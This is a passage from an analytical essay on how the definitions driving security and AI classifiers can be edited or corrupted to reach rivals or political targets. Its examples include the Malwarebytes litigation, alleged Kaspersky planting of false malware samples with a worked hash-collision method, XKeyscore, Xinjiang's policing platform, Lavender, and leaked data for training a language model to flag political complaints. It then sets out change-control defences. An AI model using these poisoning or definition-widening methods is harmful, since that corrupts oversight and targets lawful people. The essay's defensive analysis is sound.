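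In 2017 a district court relied on *Zango* to dismiss Enigma's lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2019 by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Schroeder held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. She noted that the statute's stated goals include a competitive market and greater control for users. People who choose a security program trust it to block what they would want blocked, and wouldn't expect it to suppress a useful product to hurt a competitor. She did not accept Enigma's broader argument that the law covers only material resembling the sexual, violent and harassing content it lists.

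Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute makes no exception for competitors. She argued that judges had no authority to fix the statute even if Congress had written it too broadly. Her reading is closer to the provision's text than the majority's, which relies more on the law's purposes. Malwarebytes asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges could create an exception for competitors, but the Court declined to hear the case.

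The two cases differ in that a court can now consider why a vendor classified a competitor's program as it did, though the competitor still has to prove the motive. The appeals court was reviewing a dismissal, so it asked only whether Enigma would have a valid claim if its allegations were true.

### Which labels a court can check

After Malwarebytes lost immunity, Enigma still had to show that the company had broken the law. Enigma's main federal claim was for false advertising, which requires a false statement of fact. In 2021 the district court dismissed the case again because it considered Malwarebytes' labels opinions.

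The Ninth Circuit disagreed about some of the labels in 2023. According to Clifton, when a security company calls a program "malicious" or a "threat", customers will reasonably understand that the program is malware. Malware is software written to damage a computer or gain unauthorized access to it, and experts can check whether a program fits that description. The court found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be true or false. It also revived a claim that Malwarebytes had interfered with Enigma's business relationships.

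Bumatay thought all three labels were opinions. He pointed out that a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contains at least 20 definitions of "threat", and that some "threats" were not malicious according to Malwarebytes' user guide. He also warned that security companies would hesitate to flag programs if a court might later disagree.

Both judges relied on an earlier case, *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, about a company that reviewed nutritional supplements. The company gave each product up to five stars and awarded a medal to manufacturers that met two conditions, one about manufacturing practices and one about laboratory certification of their labels. The court had treated the stars as opinion, because even a rating based on scientific criteria involves a subjective choice of criteria. It had treated the medal as a statement of fact, because anyone could check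 whether a manufacturer met the conditions.

If a definition of hostile behavior contains testable conditions, a court can check whether the operator applied it correctly, but the court has much less basis for deciding whether the operator should have replaced it with a different definition. If a marketplace publicly calls a price-comparison bot a "password thief", the bot's owner can show that it never took a password. If the marketplace says only that the bot "does not meet our trust standards", the owner may have nothing to disprove. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose vague labels, even though they make its decisions harder for users and auditors to check.

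Using a vague label doesn't always get a rival's lawsuit dismissed. Malwarebytes argued that it called Enigma's programs "threats" only because it had classified them as potentially unwanted, and that it had explained this to users. In June 2024 the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on that basis. Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints, and the court cited some from users who thought Enigma's products were malware. The court also accepted, at that stage, that the labels could count as advertising, since Malwarebytes' free software displayed "threats" near an "Upgrade Now" button.

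The latest known ruling in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* gave Malwarebytes until June 20, 2024 to answer the complaint (Judge Davila, 2024, docket entry). Nearly eight years after Malwarebytes began blocking Enigma's programs, no court had decided whether the programs were threats or whether Malwarebytes had acted to suppress a competitor.

### The case for letting vendors decide

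Malwarebytes argues that these decisions protect its users. When it won the first dismissal, its chief executive, Marcin Kleczynski, said the ruling would let all security providers "do what is right for their users" (Malwarebytes, 2017). After the second dismissal, Malwarebytes emphasized the district court's finding that it disclosed its criteria and let users restore programs from quarantine. Enigma disputes how much choice users had, saying that its programs went back into quarantine when users tried to reopen them and that the default settings made it difficult to exclude them from scans.

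The broader argument is that security companies will protect people less well if every classification can lead to a lawsuit. Eric Goldman, a law professor who helped file a brief for cybersecurity law professors in the 2019 appeal, argues in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that the ruling would paralyze these companies' decisions and make it harder for them to block unwanted software. The courts have not tested this prediction, but it deserves to be taken seriously because companies that sell intrusive or deceptive software can sue when an antivirus program blocks them, while anonymous criminals are unlikely to. A vendor worried about legal costs may therefore go easiest on the targets with the best lawyers.

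The 2019 exception also lets a company that sells scareware, or useless security software, claim that a real security vendor blocked it to suppress competition, because the two are at least formally competitors. Other vendors seem to worry more about this kind of liability than about being misclassified themselves. In *Zango*, three security companies, McAfee, PC Tools and Sunbelt, joined the Anti-Spyware Coalition in a brief supporting Kaspersky. Goldman's *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* reports that the antivirus company ESET filed a brief when Malwarebytes went to the Supreme Court. All of these companies also benefit from the freedom to classify other people's software.

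Goldman's argument is strongest for the many classifications in which a vendor has nothing to gain except satisfied customers, and weaker when the vendor is judging a direct competitor. He acknowledges in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that a free trial can frighten people into paying by finding more threats, and that labeling competitors as threats could in theory raise sales further by making the alternatives less attractive. He still thinks the 2024 order was wrong. Malwarebytes could be right about Enigma's products and also profit from blocking them, so neither its financial interest nor the quality of its criteria is enough to show whether it blocked them honestly.

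This kind of lawsuit would do little for many of the people redirection might harm. The 2019 exception is about competition, and a false advertising claim requires commercial speech and an injury. If the marketplace blocks the rights group's research tool, the group may have no lost sales and no competing product. It would need some other legal claim, and under the 2019 ruling it could not defeat Section 230 immunity merely by showing that the operator disliked its research. The price-comparison company would be in a better position to sue, but it might run out of money before it won.

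### False samples in someone else's definition

A company can also harm a rival by corrupting the rival's definition. The Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) describes allegations by two former employees of Kaspersky, the company that had defeated Zango. They said Kaspersky had spent years tricking other antivirus programs into classifying harmless files as malicious. Some of those programs then deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

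The former employees said that Kaspersky's staff first studied how rivals' products recognized malware, then made junk files with the same signatures as legitimate ones, according to Ars Technica's *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors' products* (2015). bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015) describes the alleged next step, giving mislabeled files to a service that security companies used to share malware.

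The trick works if the rival identifies files by their fingerprints and accepts shared reports without checking them. Let h(x) be the fingerprint that the rival's program computes for file x, and let L be its list of malicious fingerprints. The program blocks x whenever h(x) is in L. The saboteur takes a harmless file b and makes a junk file j such that

h(j) = h(b)

It then reports j as malware. When the rival adds h(j) to L, its program also blocks b on every computer that has it. The rival made this edit itself through its normal procedure, and its customers blame it for the damage.

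The alleged motive was partly revenge. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reports the former employees' claim that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks because he thought smaller rivals were copying his software. According to Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors*, he called the allegations false and said Reuters had published them "without a shred of evidence". He also said his company had been a victim of this kind of sabotage.

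The evidence that somebody was planting false samples is stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky was trying to hurt its competitors. Slashdot's *Former Employees Accuse Kaspersky Lab of Faking Malware* reports that the companies named as targets had previously said someone was trying to cause false alarms in their products, but that they declined to comment on the new allegations. Krebs on Security (2015) interviewed the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, who said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted others' malware reports. His account makes it more plausible that Kaspersky tested its rivals, but it suggests a different motive. The claim that Kaspersky meant to damage files on customers' computers still rests on two anonymous former employees.

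If sabotage of this kind occurred, a rule against people classifying their own competitors would not have stopped it. The employees who added the bad fingerprints worked for the companies under attack and had no reason to want the result. The marketplace could have the same problem if it barred its sales staff from changing the credential agent's definition but accepted reports from anyone. A competitor of the price-comparison bot could send convincing false reports of stolen passwords, and an honest employee would approve the entry.

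## How a definition is widened to reach political targets

A false report can add one bad entry to a definition without the operator noticing. An editor who wants to reach political targets usually needs to add many people at once, but seldom has to mention politics to do it. The editor can keep the existing definition, so that the system still catches real attackers, and add something that also covers dissidents, journalists or a minority. In the earlier notation, T(D′) then contains all of T(D) and more.

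The usual ways to widen a definition are to add entries, broaden a clause, lower a threshold, or import a list that someone else maintains. The documented cases below are all government systems or lists. Some relied on simple rules instead of AI, and most passed a name to an official who decided what to do next. But in each case, a definition determined whom officials looked at.

### Adding entries

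An entry can name a website, server or program instead of a person, and it then covers everyone who uses it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had entries of this kind in XKeyscore, a system for sifting through intercepted internet traffic. In July 2014 the German broadcasters NDR and WDR published some of its source code alongside their report *NSA targets the privacy-conscious*. The digital rights group EFF explains that definitions in the code determined whether to put a "fingerprint" on a communication. These fingerprints were labels that marked a communication for later attention, unlike the file fingerprints discussed earlier.

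Several of the definitions concerned Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits, and Tails, an operating system that leaves no trace on the computer it runs on. The code listed Tor's directory servers by address. One fingerprint marked people who searched the web for Tails, read documents about it or visited websites describing it. Another marked visitors to *Linux Journal*, a monthly magazine about open-source software. A comment in the code called the magazine an "extremist forum".

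Schneier (2014), in *NSA Targets the Privacy-Conscious for Surveillance*, describes a rule that checked whether an email was going to or coming from the address that Tor uses to hand out "bridges", which are unlisted entry points for people whose governments block the network. If so, the rule searched the body of the email for a particular web address. It therefore picked out people who were trying to get around censorship, although it did not include any terms about censorship or politics.

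The NSA had an obvious reason to be interested in Tor, since spies and terrorists also want to hide what they do online. But an entry for Tor marks everyone who uses it, and an entry for a magazine marks people who have only read about it. NDR, WDR and EFF point out that the US government helped to fund Tor, partly to help people living under authoritarian governments. Thomas Stadler, a German lawyer quoted in Statewatch's *NSA targets the privacy-conscious*, said that Tor users broke no laws.

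The rule for Tor's website excluded people believed to be in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence with one another. CIO's *Secret code indicates NSA tracks users of privacy tools, report says* suggests this was done to comply with limits on collecting citizens' data. The rules for Tails and *Linux Journal* had no such exclusion. Whoever wrote the code knew how to exclude people by country but did so in only one of the rules, and the published code doesn't explain why.

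The code shows whom XKeyscore marked, but not what the NSA did with the results. The agency told the broadcasters that it had no use for the communications of people who weren't foreign intelligence targets. Little has become public since. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed XKeyscore, but the review was classified, and in 2021 board member Travis LeBlanc publicly criticized it as inadequate. How long these entries stayed in force isn't publicly known.

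### Broadening a clause

An editor can make a clause cover more people by adding an alternative with "or", or by deleting a condition that follows "and". For any two conditions A and B,

T(A) ⊆ T(A or B)  and  T(A and B) ⊆ T(A)

Both changes still cover everyone the old definition covered, so tests on known attackers will still pass. The marketplace's "or collect data at scale without consent" was a change of the first kind. An editor can also leave the clause unchanged and redefine a word in it, such as "terrorism" or "extremism".

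Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use a system that defines suspicious behavior very broadly. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. Its supplier, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism by flagging unusual activity. That purpose already widens the definition from violent acts to possible signs of them, which can include many harmless activities that are merely unusual.

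Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, describes what the authorities counted as suspicious. The organization had obtained the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform, in a version from November 2017, and the Berlin security company Cure53 took its code apart. The signs included:

- using more electricity than "normal", or a phone registered to someone else;
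- avoiding the front door and not socializing with neighbors;
- staying abroad "too long", or being related to someone with a new phone number;
- using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic;
- donating to mosques or preaching the Quran without authorization.

Much of the platform appeared to run on simple conditional rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the system would prompt an officer to investigate. The officer received the person's details and a list of questions, then filled in a feedback form and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious. Officials could also assign someone to one of 36 "person types" that the authorities were watching. Human Rights Watch found that the platform helped generate lists of people for officials to consider detaining.

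A definition with many clauses can flag a large share of the population even if each clause flags few people. Suppose that a definition has 36 clauses and each one independently flags 1% of innocent people. The share flagged at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Human Rights Watch doesn't report how often each of the platform's rules matched, so the figure is only an illustration. In reality the clauses would overlap, which would lower the total, but some of them, such as the one about WhatsApp, would probably flag far more than 1%.

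Chinese authorities defended the surveillance as a way to fight terrorism. Violent attacks had taken place in Xinjiang, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and in 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. Some of the app's instructions did concern violence, such as those to check phones for violent recordings and watch the families of suicide bombers. But the word "terrorism" appeared on only one feedback form in the code that Human Rights Watch examined, and most of the listed behavior had no clear connection to it. The law was also already broad, punishing "abnormal" beards and baby names that "exaggerate religious fervor".

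Human Rights Watch examined one version of the app and never saw the central system. Its evidence shows how broad the definition was in late 2017, but not who broadened it or what an earlier version contained.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked government papers. According to one of them, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious" during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706.

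### Lowering a threshold

When real attackers are rare, nearly everyone whom a lower threshold adds to the targets can be innocent.

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are hostile. With a high threshold, it detects 80% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The editor then lowers the threshold, which raises the detection rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 2%.

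| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Other people flagged | 999 | 19,980 |
| Total flagged | 1,799 | 20,930 |
| Share of those flagged who are hostile | 44% | 4.5% |

If π is the hostile share of the population, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the last row is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

The editor could truthfully report that the system now catches 95% of hostile people instead of 80% and still clears 98% of everyone else. But the change added 19,131 people to the target list, and only 150 of them are hostile. The result depends heavily on π. If 10,000 of the million were hostile instead of 1,000, the hostile share of those flagged would fall from 89% to 32%. That is still a large drop, but the list would be much more accurate than it is with 1,000 hostile people.

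Human review also becomes harder. At one hour per case, an analyst working full time could check 1,799 people in less than a year, but 20,930 would take more than ten years. An operator that doesn't hire more analysts has to spend less time on each person.

The best-known account of such a system concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its formal purpose was to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. *‘Lavender’* reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

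One of the officers said that number depended on where the military set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, the system began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. These people work for or alongside a Hamas government, so their contacts and movements may resemble those of its fighters. Lowering the threshold adds the people who most resemble the original targets. In a political setting, those might be a banned party's lawyers, its members' relatives and people who interview them.

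In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source called the officers a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 20,930 cases in the example in about 116 hours. The officers also told +972 that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. Even if that figure was right, it would apply only to the threshold in use at the time. Accuracy would probably be lower among the people added by lowering the threshold.

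The military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law. The military also says that it attacks only terror operatives and tries to minimize civilian casualties (The Times of Israel, *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company*, 2026).

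The two accounts differ on whether anyone really checked the names. Other journalists and human rights groups have since examined Israel's use of AI in the war, but the military has not released the scores or thresholds that would settle the question. +972 reported that the officers lowered the threshold because they were under pressure to produce more targets, and did not allege that they used Lavender to find political critics.

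### Importing a list

An operator can also define hostility by pointing to somebody else's list. Let L be a government's list of terrorist organizations, and suppose that an online service removes whatever supports an organization on it:

T = { x : x supports some g in L }

When the government adds a name to the list L, the set of targets grows on every service that uses L, without anyone there having to edit the policy. In Britain, the home secretary can ban, or "proscribe", an organization under the Terrorism Act 2000. Belonging to a proscribed organization or inviting support for it is then a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

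In July 2025 Britain proscribed Palestine Action, a group founded in 2020 that tried to disrupt companies it linked to arms for Israel. Many of its several hundred actions involved blocking or occupying premises, breaking windows or spraying graffiti, according to The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026). Some went much further, including a June 2025 break-in at a Royal Air Force base in which activists did £7 million of damage to aircraft, according to The Times of Israel.

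The ban changed what online services had to do under the Online Safety Act. *Palestine Action ruling*, by the digital rights campaigner Open Rights Group, explains that a service must remove content supporting the banned group when it finds the content or someone reports it. Open Rights Group considers this excessive. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the communications regulator, that it would block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if X decided that a proscribed organization ran them (Ofcom, 2026). The promise covers every proscribed organization, including any that the government adds to the list later.

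A list of banned groups doesn't define what a moderator or a model should count as support. In August 2025, Open Rights Group and other organizations warned that services might confuse support for Palestinians with support for Palestine Action, or treat an objection to the ban as support for the group. Arab News' *Pro-Palestine online content in UK risks censorship, rights groups warn* reports that the regulator replied that it had given services detailed guidance on identifying illegal material. In February 2026, Open Rights Group's *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* claimed that removals had increased on Instagram, TikTok and X and that algorithms were hiding posts in solidarity with Palestinians. It gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much lawful speech the services removed or how much of the increase came from the ban.

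Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests* (2026) reports that British police made 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, and that 3,630 of them were of people expressing support for or solidarity with Palestine Action. Many had held signs or worn T-shirts. The ban therefore made terrorism suspects of thousands of people who had damaged nothing.

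The government bases its case on Palestine Action's conduct, saying that the group's campaign escalated after the war in Gaza began and caused serious damage to property, which can count as terrorism under British law even if nobody intends to endanger life. It also points to violence against people. During a raid on a factory of the Israeli defense company Elbit Systems in August 2024, an activist hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine. On December 3, 2026, a jury convicted eight activists of burglary and criminal damage over another of the three attacks the government had cited as terrorism. It also convicted six of them of violent disorder.

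Two Jewish organizations told the Supreme Court that activists had also attacked Jewish charities and businesses, according to Jewish News' *Lifting Palestine Action ban would ‘re-arm sinister and dangerous movement’*. A coalition of Jewish groups that supports Palestinian rights disputed that Palestine Action had targeted the Jewish community.

Opponents say the ban was disproportionate. Lawyers for Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, point out that officials had assessed only three of its 385 actions as meeting the legal definition of terrorism. That is about 0.8%, which The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) gives as one per cent. The two sides differ partly because the government argues from the group's most serious actions and Ammori from its typical ones. Most of the people arrested took part in neither kind of action.

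The courts have also disagreed. In February 2026 three High Court judges found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful. On June 15 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted lawfully, as ABC News' *UK’s ban on Palestine Action was lawful, Court of Appeal says* (2026) reports. Five Supreme Court justices heard Ammori's appeal in early November and had not ruled by December 3. The ban has stayed in force throughout.

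The months between the first two rulings showed how slowly an imported entry can be removed from a definition. Soon after the High Court's decision, London's police said they would stop arresting people at protests for supporting the group but would keep gathering evidence. Online services still had to remove supportive content. Adding a name to a list can start such removals automatically, but deleting the name doesn't restore the removed content. Open Rights Group asked the regulator whether services would have to restore the posts and dismantle their filters if the government lost.

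Other governments can also copy an entry or make a similar one. The United States designated Palestine Action a terrorist group in August 2026. A service that follows both the US and British lists may have to keep treating the group as hostile even if the UK Supreme Court lifts the British ban.

### Political definitions for language models

The officials who built the Xinjiang platform had to specify suspicious behavior in rules and menus. A language model can apply descriptions that would be hard to write as rules, such as "complaints about local officials" or "indirect criticism of the army".

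In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset that appeared to serve this purpose. A security researcher had found it in an unsecured database on a Baidu server, though nothing showed that Baidu had made it. It contained about 133,000 pieces of text, some from as late as December 2024, along with instructions for an unnamed language model to flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. High-priority subjects included pollution, food safety scandals, fraud, labor disputes and political satire. One text complained about corrupt police officers shaking down business owners.

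The stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to censorship and propaganda in China. The dataset is good evidence that somebody was preparing a model to find political complaints. It doesn't show who built the system, whether anyone used it on live posts, or what happened to the people who wrote them.

OpenAI has described similar efforts by users whose accounts it banned. In a February 2025 report, it said that people probably based in China had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent its findings to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not verify that claim, and the tool seemed to run on other companies' models. Its October 2025 report described a user who asked for help planning a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would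 compare travel bookings with police records. Here the definition named an ethnic group. OpenAI saw only a request for a proposal and did not see a working system.

These reports depend on people asking an American company's chatbot for help. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves the company no record of its requests. If a model refuses to help with one part of the work, the user may just switch to another.

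*Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) collects further examples of governments using digital tools against critics abroad. One is a monitoring system in Egypt that scanned social media for 26 topics, including terrorism, defamation of religion and calls for illegal demonstrations. The full list is secret. Harrison and Wisniak also warn that governments can use software for detecting terrorist financing to flag small donations to opposition groups. But many of their scenarios are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a government used AI or simpler software. The public evidence that governments want language models with political definitions is therefore stronger than the evidence about how widely they use them.

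### Telling redirection from honest widening

A definition can widen because the threat has changed. If attackers start hiding stolen passwords in bulk downloads, the marketplace has a good reason to watch bulk downloads, and the new rule may catch the rights group's research tool by accident. An operator who wants to stop the research could write the same rule, so an investigator would need evidence beyond its wording to tell the two cases apart.

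Timing is weak evidence that a definition was widened to reach political targets. This explanation becomes more plausible if the operator broadened the rule the week after the targeted group published a damaging report and no attack had taken place. But a real attack doesn't prove that the change was honest, because whoever edits the definition can wait for an attack and use it as a reason. The bombing in Urumqi was a real attack, but it doesn't explain why officials should investigate people who avoid using their front doors.

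An auditor can get better evidence by properly investigating a random sample of the people the edit added (those in T(D′) but outside T(D)) and calculating what share were hostile. In the threshold example, that share would be 150 out of 19,131, or 0.8%. A low share can still be acceptable if the system only asks for a second login, but it would be indefensible if the system killed people. An honest editor may not have expected such a poor result, but one who sees it and keeps the rule needs another explanation, such as an unusually severe threat.

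The investigator can also check whether a narrower edit would have worked. The marketplace could have required both a bulk download and a sign of stolen credentials. If an engineer proposed that version, tests showed that it caught the same attackers, and the operator still chose the broader one, the operator probably wanted the extra targets. In the Palestine Action case, Ammori's supporters can point out that prosecutors convicted the activists of ordinary crimes without needing the ban. The government can answer that prosecuting individuals after each raid had not stopped the campaign.

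Unequal treatment of similar conduct is often the most revealing evidence. The operator exempted the marketplace's own analytics agent, which collects as much data as the research tool. This suggests that the operator's concern was not data collection. Comparisons between political groups are harder to settle. Ammori's lawyer argued that the suffragettes had used tactics similar to or more extreme than Palestine Action's, but the Court of Appeal rejected comparisons of that kind.

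Drafts, emails and test cases can show intent directly. If an editor tries several wordings against a list of activists and keeps the one that catches most of them, the record of those tests is very strong evidence of redirection. XKeyscore's "extremist forum" comment is much weaker evidence. It shows what a programmer wrote about a magazine's readers, but not whether senior officials agreed or had even seen the entry.

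On this evidence, the Xinjiang platform is the clearest case of political use, because many of its clauses described peaceful behavior and officials detained many of the people it flagged. The British government made its decision publicly, gave reasons and has had to defend them in court, so "concealed redirection" describes the ban poorly. The ban may still have been unjustified, and services may have removed too much.

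Sometimes a definition widens without any one person widening it for political ends. Human Rights Watch found that the Xinjiang app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and that officials who failed to carry out the wider crackdown risked being detained as disloyal. This gave them good reason to record doubtful cases as suspicious. The officers who spoke to +972 described constant pressure for more targets. An investigator who looks only for a secret order might find none in either place, because officials had their own reasons to flag more people.

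## Change control for the definition

Change control puts every edit to the definition through the same procedure, whether its author is an official under pressure to find more targets or a manager with a commercial motive. In a thorough procedure, the author proposes the edit and gives a reason, an independent person reviews it, and engineers test it against protected cases, which are examples of lawful behavior that the definition must never flag. Someone other than the author then approves the edit. The operator releases it in stages, records it permanently, and either sets an expiry date or keeps the means to reverse it.

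### One edit from proposal to expiry

Suppose a sales manager at the marketplace wants to get rid of the price-comparison bot. She proposes adding "or collect data at scale without consent" to the credential agent's trigger definition and cites user privacy as her reason. If the proposal form requires only the new wording and a reason, the edit passes, because the reason is respectable and fits the wording.

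A better form would also list the agents that the edit would newly flag. Engineers can produce this list by running D and D′ on last month's activity and recording every agent that only D′ flags. Here the list would contain the price bot and the rights group's research tool, and the manager would have to explain in writing how blocking them protects anyone's privacy. This safeguard takes little effort and works even if nobody foresaw who the victims would be, but it misses any victim that wasn't active last month.

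The reviewer should work outside the manager's department and have the authority to object to the rule itself. They might ask why the rule doesn't cover the operator's own analytics agent, or whether a narrower version would be enough. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the marketplace's sales has a reason not to question the privacy wording.

Testing stops the edit only if somebody has already written a protected case that resembles one of the two tools. Otherwise the edit goes on to approval, where separation of duties should prevent the manager from putting her own edit into effect. The software has to enforce this, because she can skip every earlier step if she has the password to the settings file.

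In a staged release, the operator might first have the defensive agent record what it would have blocked under D′, then apply D′ to a small group of agents, and then to all of them. This works well for finding mistakes that affect many agents, but it is unlikely to catch this edit. If the small group is a random 5% of agents, the chance that it contains neither of the two tools is 0.95², or about 90%. Even if it contains one, a single extra revoked token among thousands of agents wouldn't look like a fault.

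The permanent record lets an investigator find out later who asked for the change, what reason they gave and which agents were listed as newly flagged, but it doesn't stop the change either. It should include the model version, threshold and settings as well as the text of the definition. The manager must not be able to alter the record.

If the edit expires after six months, the manager has to defend it again to keep it, with six months of evidence about whom it blocked. Reversing the edit restores the old definition at once, but the rights group still won't have the advertisements it couldn't collect while the edit was in force.

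### Protected cases as tests

Let K be the set of protected cases. An edit passes the test if

T(D′) ∩ K = ∅

which means that the new definition flags nothing in K. Suppose the marketplace's set contains a shopper's agent that compares two products and a program that reads pages aloud to blind customers. The sales manager's edit would pass, because neither program collects data at scale. If the set also contains a research tool that gathers advertisements to look for discrimination, the edit should fail.

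Somebody therefore has to think of the case before anyone edits the definition, and the people best placed to do so are often outside the company. The rights group could ask the marketplace to add its tool to the protected cases. The price-comparison company could ask too, but the marketplace might sincerely believe that a competitor has no right to copy its listings. Protected cases work best for conduct that the operator would be embarrassed to call hostile in public, and they are less help to a competitor whose conduct is in dispute.

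Anyone who can edit K can defeat the test. If the sales manager can delete the research tool's case, she can do so in March and then propose her clause in April. The operator should therefore make it harder to delete a protected case than to change the definition, and should treat any deletion as a warning about the next edit.

A fixed set of cases can also leave part of the definition untested. If every protected case describes an agent that makes 50 requests a day, none of them tests the words "at scale". Engineers can reduce this risk by changing one feature of each case at a time (the volume of requests or the agent's owner, purpose or permissions) and asking lawyers which variants are still lawful.

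A policy-conditioned classifier may clear a case on one run and flag it on the next, so engineers should run each protected case several times. They should also vary the record slightly between runs to keep the model from repeating the same mistake.

Attackers who can read the protected cases may imitate them. The marketplace can limit this by protecting behavior rather than identities. If the research tool starts using someone else's password, its record no longer matches the protected case and it can be flagged under the definition. The operator might also publish some cases and keep others private, but outsiders could not check the private ones.

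### What the NIST controls cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Three of its controls apply directly to edit rights: configuration change control (CM-3), access restrictions for change (CM-5), and separation of duties (AC-5).

CM-3 contains much of the procedure above. According to STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control*, an organization must review each proposed change with explicit attention to security and privacy, approve or reject it, document the decision, keep records and monitor the process. The discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes configuration settings, operational procedures and unauthorized changes, so the control could apply to a policy text, a threshold or a list entry as well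 as code.

However, CM-3 first requires the organization to decide which types of change to control. The marketplace could decide that policy text is ordinary content, let the sales manager rewrite it freely, and still satisfy the wording of CM-3.

| Control | What it is for | Does it cover policy text and detection content? |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Reviewing, approving and recording changes | Yes, if the organization lists them as controlled changes |
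| CM-4 | Analyzing a change's effects on security and privacy | Yes, if the organization treats an edit as a change to the system |
| CM-5 | Limiting who can make changes | Yes, on the same condition |
| AC-5 | Dividing duties among different people | Yes, if writing and approving definitions are among those duties |
| SA-11 and SA-15 | Testing and quality checks by developers | Mainly code and models |

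All three main controls cover more than code. The developer controls in the last row come closest to covering only code, because an operator who rewrites a policy has not built a new model to test. Of these controls, CM-4 most nearly addresses whom an edit would hurt. According to its discussion, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, organizations should consider how a change creates new risks to individuals' privacy. However, losing access to a marketplace isn't obviously a privacy risk, and none of these controls specifically requires protected cases.

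NIST also has a stricter version of CM-3 for systems whose failure would do the most damage. CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists an added requirement for automated tools that document changes, notify people and block unapproved edits. Blocking these edits automatically protects the definition much better than a written rule against them.

NIST has been adapting the catalog to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. In a draft outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". It also adds "model configuration artifacts" to the record of a system's approved state. These might include a policy text, although the outline never mentions prompts or policies. CM-3 and CM-5 appear only in a list of controls that NIST might add, and the outline gives no guidance on them. AC-5 isn't on that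 list, but NIST assumes that an organization already uses its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which includes AC-5.

The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. A planned overlay for generative AI would suit policy text better. NIST had planned to issue the first public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. On October 20, 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing later than the January outline, though it announced the project's new name. Operators of policy-conditioned classifiers can sensibly apply the general controls today, but NIST has not yet told them to treat policy text like code.

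### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, the security company whose system for stopping AI agents appeared earlier, once checked its definitions much less strictly than its code. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and receives two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), updates containing code and AI models went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, early adopters and finally everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

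The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, told the software which behavior to observe, detect or prevent. An automated validator checked these updates before CrowdStrike released them. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress the company had neither phased them in nor tested them as thoroughly as code.

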